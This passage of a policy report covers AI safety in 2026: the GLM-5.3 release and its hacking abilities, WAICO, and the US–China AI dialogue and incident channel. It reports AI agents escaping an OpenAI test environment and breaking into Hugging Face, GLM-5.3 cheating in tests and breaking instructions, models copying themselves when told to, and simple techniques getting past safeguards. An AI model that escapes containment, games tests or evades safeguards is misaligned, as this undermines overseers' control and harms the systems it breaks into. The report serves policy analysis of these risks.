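Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 online on 14 August but held back the weights, the model's trained parameters, for two weeks. The company said it needed time to strengthen the safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a Concordia AI researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

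In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a trailing competitor has a reason to skip this kind of precaution, so even a two-week delay is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But the delay may not have achieved much. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the weights can run the model without those systems and retrain it to stop refusing.

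*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so this comparison deserves more caution than CAISI's. On the browser test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of these abilities, and less than five months later anyone could download a model nearly as good at this task.

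Testers without a competing product also found reasons for concern. The AI security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model also broke instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attacks was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

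### Chinese tests and the advantage of closed models

Chinese researchers have tested Chinese and American models for dangers that the CAC's assessment leaves out. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University gave two open-weight models tools to act as agents and told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for Meta's Llama. The test did not show that the models would copy themselves unprompted.

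The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its own framework to Chinese and American models in July 2025. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but that result is now out of date. The finding that no model crossed a red line depends on thresholds that the laboratory helped to write.

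American models have resisted jailbreaks better than Chinese ones in several tests. Much of this advantage comes from keeping models closed, which lets developers run filters and watch for abuse. An American company that published a model's weights would lose most of it.

### How Chinese models reach American products

An open-weight model retains some of the choices its developer made during training, such as what it refuses and how it talks about politics. A foreign company can download the model, adapt it with its own data, rename it and put it in a product without customers ever learning where it came from. The download does not include the developer's online filters, and the CAC's assessment applies only to services for the public in China.

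Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They also found that no American open-weight model can compete at the same price and performance. Their investigation ran from April 2026 until they published their report on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

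The chairmen compare these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. They argue that an AI model could be harder to remove because copies and adapted versions are difficult to trace. They also mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

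Much of this is an argument about dependence on China that would apply even if the models were perfectly safe. The safety concern is that a model might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders can't fully judge how strong the evidence is for this concern. The more certain risk, which the testers found, is that people can easily turn these models to harmful uses.

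A company that imports a model also has more control over it than the Huawei comparison suggests. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the retrained model. A company can add its own filters or train the model to resist hijacking. Most small companies probably lack the staff to do this well and will use the model with few changes.

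American models may also influence Chinese ones. According to the chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. This can transfer an American model's abilities without its safeguards, because the developer can leave refusals out of the training data.

The House chairmen want to build up American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such a ban could reduce the government's exposure, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

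### When closed models refused to help

In summer 2026, some AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* places the break-in a few weeks before GLM-5.3 came out.

Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the UN Security Council about this on 23 September. He argued that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

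Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has a commercial reason to make this argument. But the problem he describes is real, because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. To find out how an intruder got in, a defender may need a model to analyse malicious code or reproduce an attack. A filter can't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers by the request alone. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks, which can be seen as a safety fault but is also what a defender needs.

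Project Glasswing is one solution. It gives vetted defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards, but they must apply before the emergency, and the June export order showed that a government can withdraw their access overnight. The Hugging Face episode is therefore a good argument for having some models that defenders can run themselves. It is a weaker argument for relying on China to supply them, because a capable American open-weight model would have served Hugging Face equally well.

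### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is offering other countries an international organization along with these models. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

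Reports of WAICO's size differ mainly because governments kept joining. Twenty-nine signed on the first day, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also lists Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, for a total of 37. By November the count was 38.

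A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, lists three priorities:

- help developing countries build AI skills and get access to the technology
- match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage joint open-source projects
- support the United Nations' work on AI

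At the launch, President Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Many governments want this kind of help. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

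China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first member to ratify it, and the organization was still preparing to start full operations (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

WAICO has not yet set any safety standards. Its founding agreement says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)), but these terms are too general for a developer to test against. Its three priorities do not include testing, although China's own plan for global AI governance (Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)) called for a risk-testing system and information sharing about threats. At the launch, UN Secretary-General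 António Guterres asked for mutually recognized standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. The Council could set up a working group to write such standards.

Chinese standards may spread through WAICO without any vote. If a ministry with few experts gets its training, cloud computing and models from China, it will probably adopt the tests that come with them. The effect on safety would depend on which tests it adopts. A ministry that used the CAC's list of 31 risks would learn a lot about policing speech and little about hacking, whereas the Shanghai laboratory's framework covers much of what the British institute looks for.

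A country can use the methods of both WAICO and the institutes' network. Kenya belongs to both, and WAICO's other members could use the network's publicly available guidance without joining.

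## The US–China dialogue and AI incident channel

The United States has not joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China has not joined the network of AI safety institutes, so the two countries have no common body for discussing AI accidents. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The agreement is only a few sentences long and leaves most practical details open.

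### From Beijing to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to China's foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

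Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was expected to lead the American delegation (Quartz, 2026), met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The meeting was formally part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, but China's commerce ministry counts it as the first AI dialogue (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

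Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, while Xi was in Washington. He posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The White House announced the agreement late the next evening.

### What the two texts commit to

Each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both.

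| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |

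The American and Chinese versions differ slightly. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

The US and Chinese governments promised to build an AI incident channel but did not commit to sharing anything through it. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would tell each other. Neither text would have required Washington to warn Beijing if the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead.

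The texts also don't specify who would answer a call. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews. A warning about AI would need to reach the people who defend computer networks, probably within hours, but the officials who negotiated this channel mostly work on trade.

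The texts also do not set out what should happen after an alert. Neither government has promised to help if it receives one, to keep the information secret or to refrain from exploiting it. A warning that an agent got in through a particular software flaw also reveals the flaw to the other side's hackers. The two governments separately plan a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained which channel they would use if an AI agent entered a military network.

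### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. This is the part of the talks most relevant to safety standards, and it goes further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. He also said the two countries had launched the dialogue (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

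Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They issued no AI rules. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

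The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would be broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define "major", the Chinese account does not mention military decisions, and outsiders could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. The commitment also does not affect how companies test commercial models.

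Trump's remarks that day are hard to reconcile. He told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He then told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured safety rules and would work on "reasonable" ones (Nieuws.nl, *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, 2026). In an NBC interview, he reportedly spoke of minimum guardrails but said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He may oppose rules written by an international body and still accept a bilateral deal, but he has not said what he would want in one.

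The promised November session of the AI dialogue may not have taken place. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December, although officials could have met privately. A meeting in Beijing on 12 November was a general political dialogue attended by party representatives, businesspeople and think tanks, not the AI session (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

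### Why rivals might agree on a minimum

Some AI incidents that start in the United States or China would directly harm the other country. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Shanghai as easily as a server in Texas, and criminals anywhere can use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank. Neither government can protect its citizens from such incidents just by regulating its own companies, so each has a selfish reason to want the other to take precautions.

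The other common interest is in avoiding a war that nobody intended. Suppose Chinese officials find an AI agent inside a power company's network and trace it to the United States. At first they think an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose also that the American government would report 90% of real accidents through the channel, but would falsely describe 30% of its attacks as accidents. After a message that the intrusion was an accident, the chance that it is an attack is

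0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

The message halves the suspicion only because the Americans are less likely to send it when it is false than when it is true. If they also sent it in 90% of attacks, the suspicion would stay at 50%. An alert is therefore more useful if it contains something the other side can check, such as the agent's logs or a way to shut the agent down.

Receiving no message is also evidence of an attack, and with the original numbers it raises the chance of one to about 88%. So a channel that both sides rely on could make an accident more dangerous if the government responsible does not know about it. This could easily happen in the United States, where Trump's June executive order does not oblige developers to report incidents and California's law sends reports to a state office. A channel between governments probably works only if developers must report incidents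 to their own national government.

A developer can also report an escape without delaying its next release, so the conflict between safety and speed in Armstrong and colleagues' race model hardly arises. If the channel prevented a few false accusations, it might even reduce the enmity that leads developers in that model to cut safety.

At a UN Security Council session on 23 September, two days before the agreement, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that each side could verify. This is sensible for rivals who expect each other to cheat, because a small agreement does little harm if it fails and gives both sides a record to judge before they risk more. But some small agreements are much easier to verify than others. Even an alert channel can be only partly verified, because others can check whether the responsible government gave a warning only if the accident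 becomes public.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same session that his company had slowed its development in the past. If so, a leading developer can sometimes tolerate a delay, contrary to the usual argument against safety rules. But a company that slows down voluntarily can choose when to start and stop, so his remark is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay that a foreign rival had helped to set.

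### Reasons for doubt

The two governments want different things from the talks. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump rejected something close to this in Shenzhen. China can gain prestige from proposing global rules even if none are adopted. Trump's objections leave room for an incident channel, but much less for a common duty on developers.

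Chips are a continuing source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, while insisting that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. The leaders still met, but the dispute makes it harder to persuade Chinese officials that American safety proposals are only about safety.

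According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its controls further. Americans can be suspicious too. If both countries agreed to delay risky models, American companies that broke the agreement would face lawsuits and leaks, while a Chinese company might be able to ignore it quietly. Either side could also propose a precaution that would slow its rival more than itself. These suspicions are much more damaging to a limit on development than to an alert channel, because an alert channel doesn't slow either side.

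Alleged theft is a more direct problem for the channel. American investigators accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, and Asia Times lists intellectual property among the main subjects planned for the September summit. A useful accident report might describe how a model works or how someone got past its safeguards. American companies will not want their government to share those details with people they believe are stealing from them.

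The channel might also close when it is most needed. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI talks began inside trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Putting the channel under permanent staff who do not handle trade would make it less likely to become a bargaining chip.

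### From an alert to a safety standard

An alert channel deals with accidents that have happened or seem imminent, whereas a safety standard changes how a developer builds or tests a model beforehand. The nuclear industry has separate treaties for these purposes. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until two days after the explosion, when Sweden had already detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. It contains no rules for designing or running a reactor. Those came in 1994, in a second convention that commits members to basic safety duties and requires them to submit reports for other countries to review.

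The September agreement still does less than the first of these treaties, because it doesn't define an incident or require incidents to be reported. It would become a safety standard if both governments adopted the same written test and required their developers to run it before release. Bessent's exchange of best practices could lead to such a test, but each side could also take part without changing its practices.

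A test of whether an agent escapes from a closed environment would be a plausible start. Both countries would suffer from an escape, and officials could agree on the procedure without revealing how to build a weapon. China could add the test to the assessment that chatbots must already pass, though it would have to extend that assessment to models released only for download. The United States has no compulsory assessment, so Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring the test.

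Test results would be harder for China to check than for the United States. American testers can download many Chinese models and repeat a test, but the best American models are closed. Chinese officials would have to trust the developers' reports unless Washington allowed them or testers from a mutually trusted country to watch the test.
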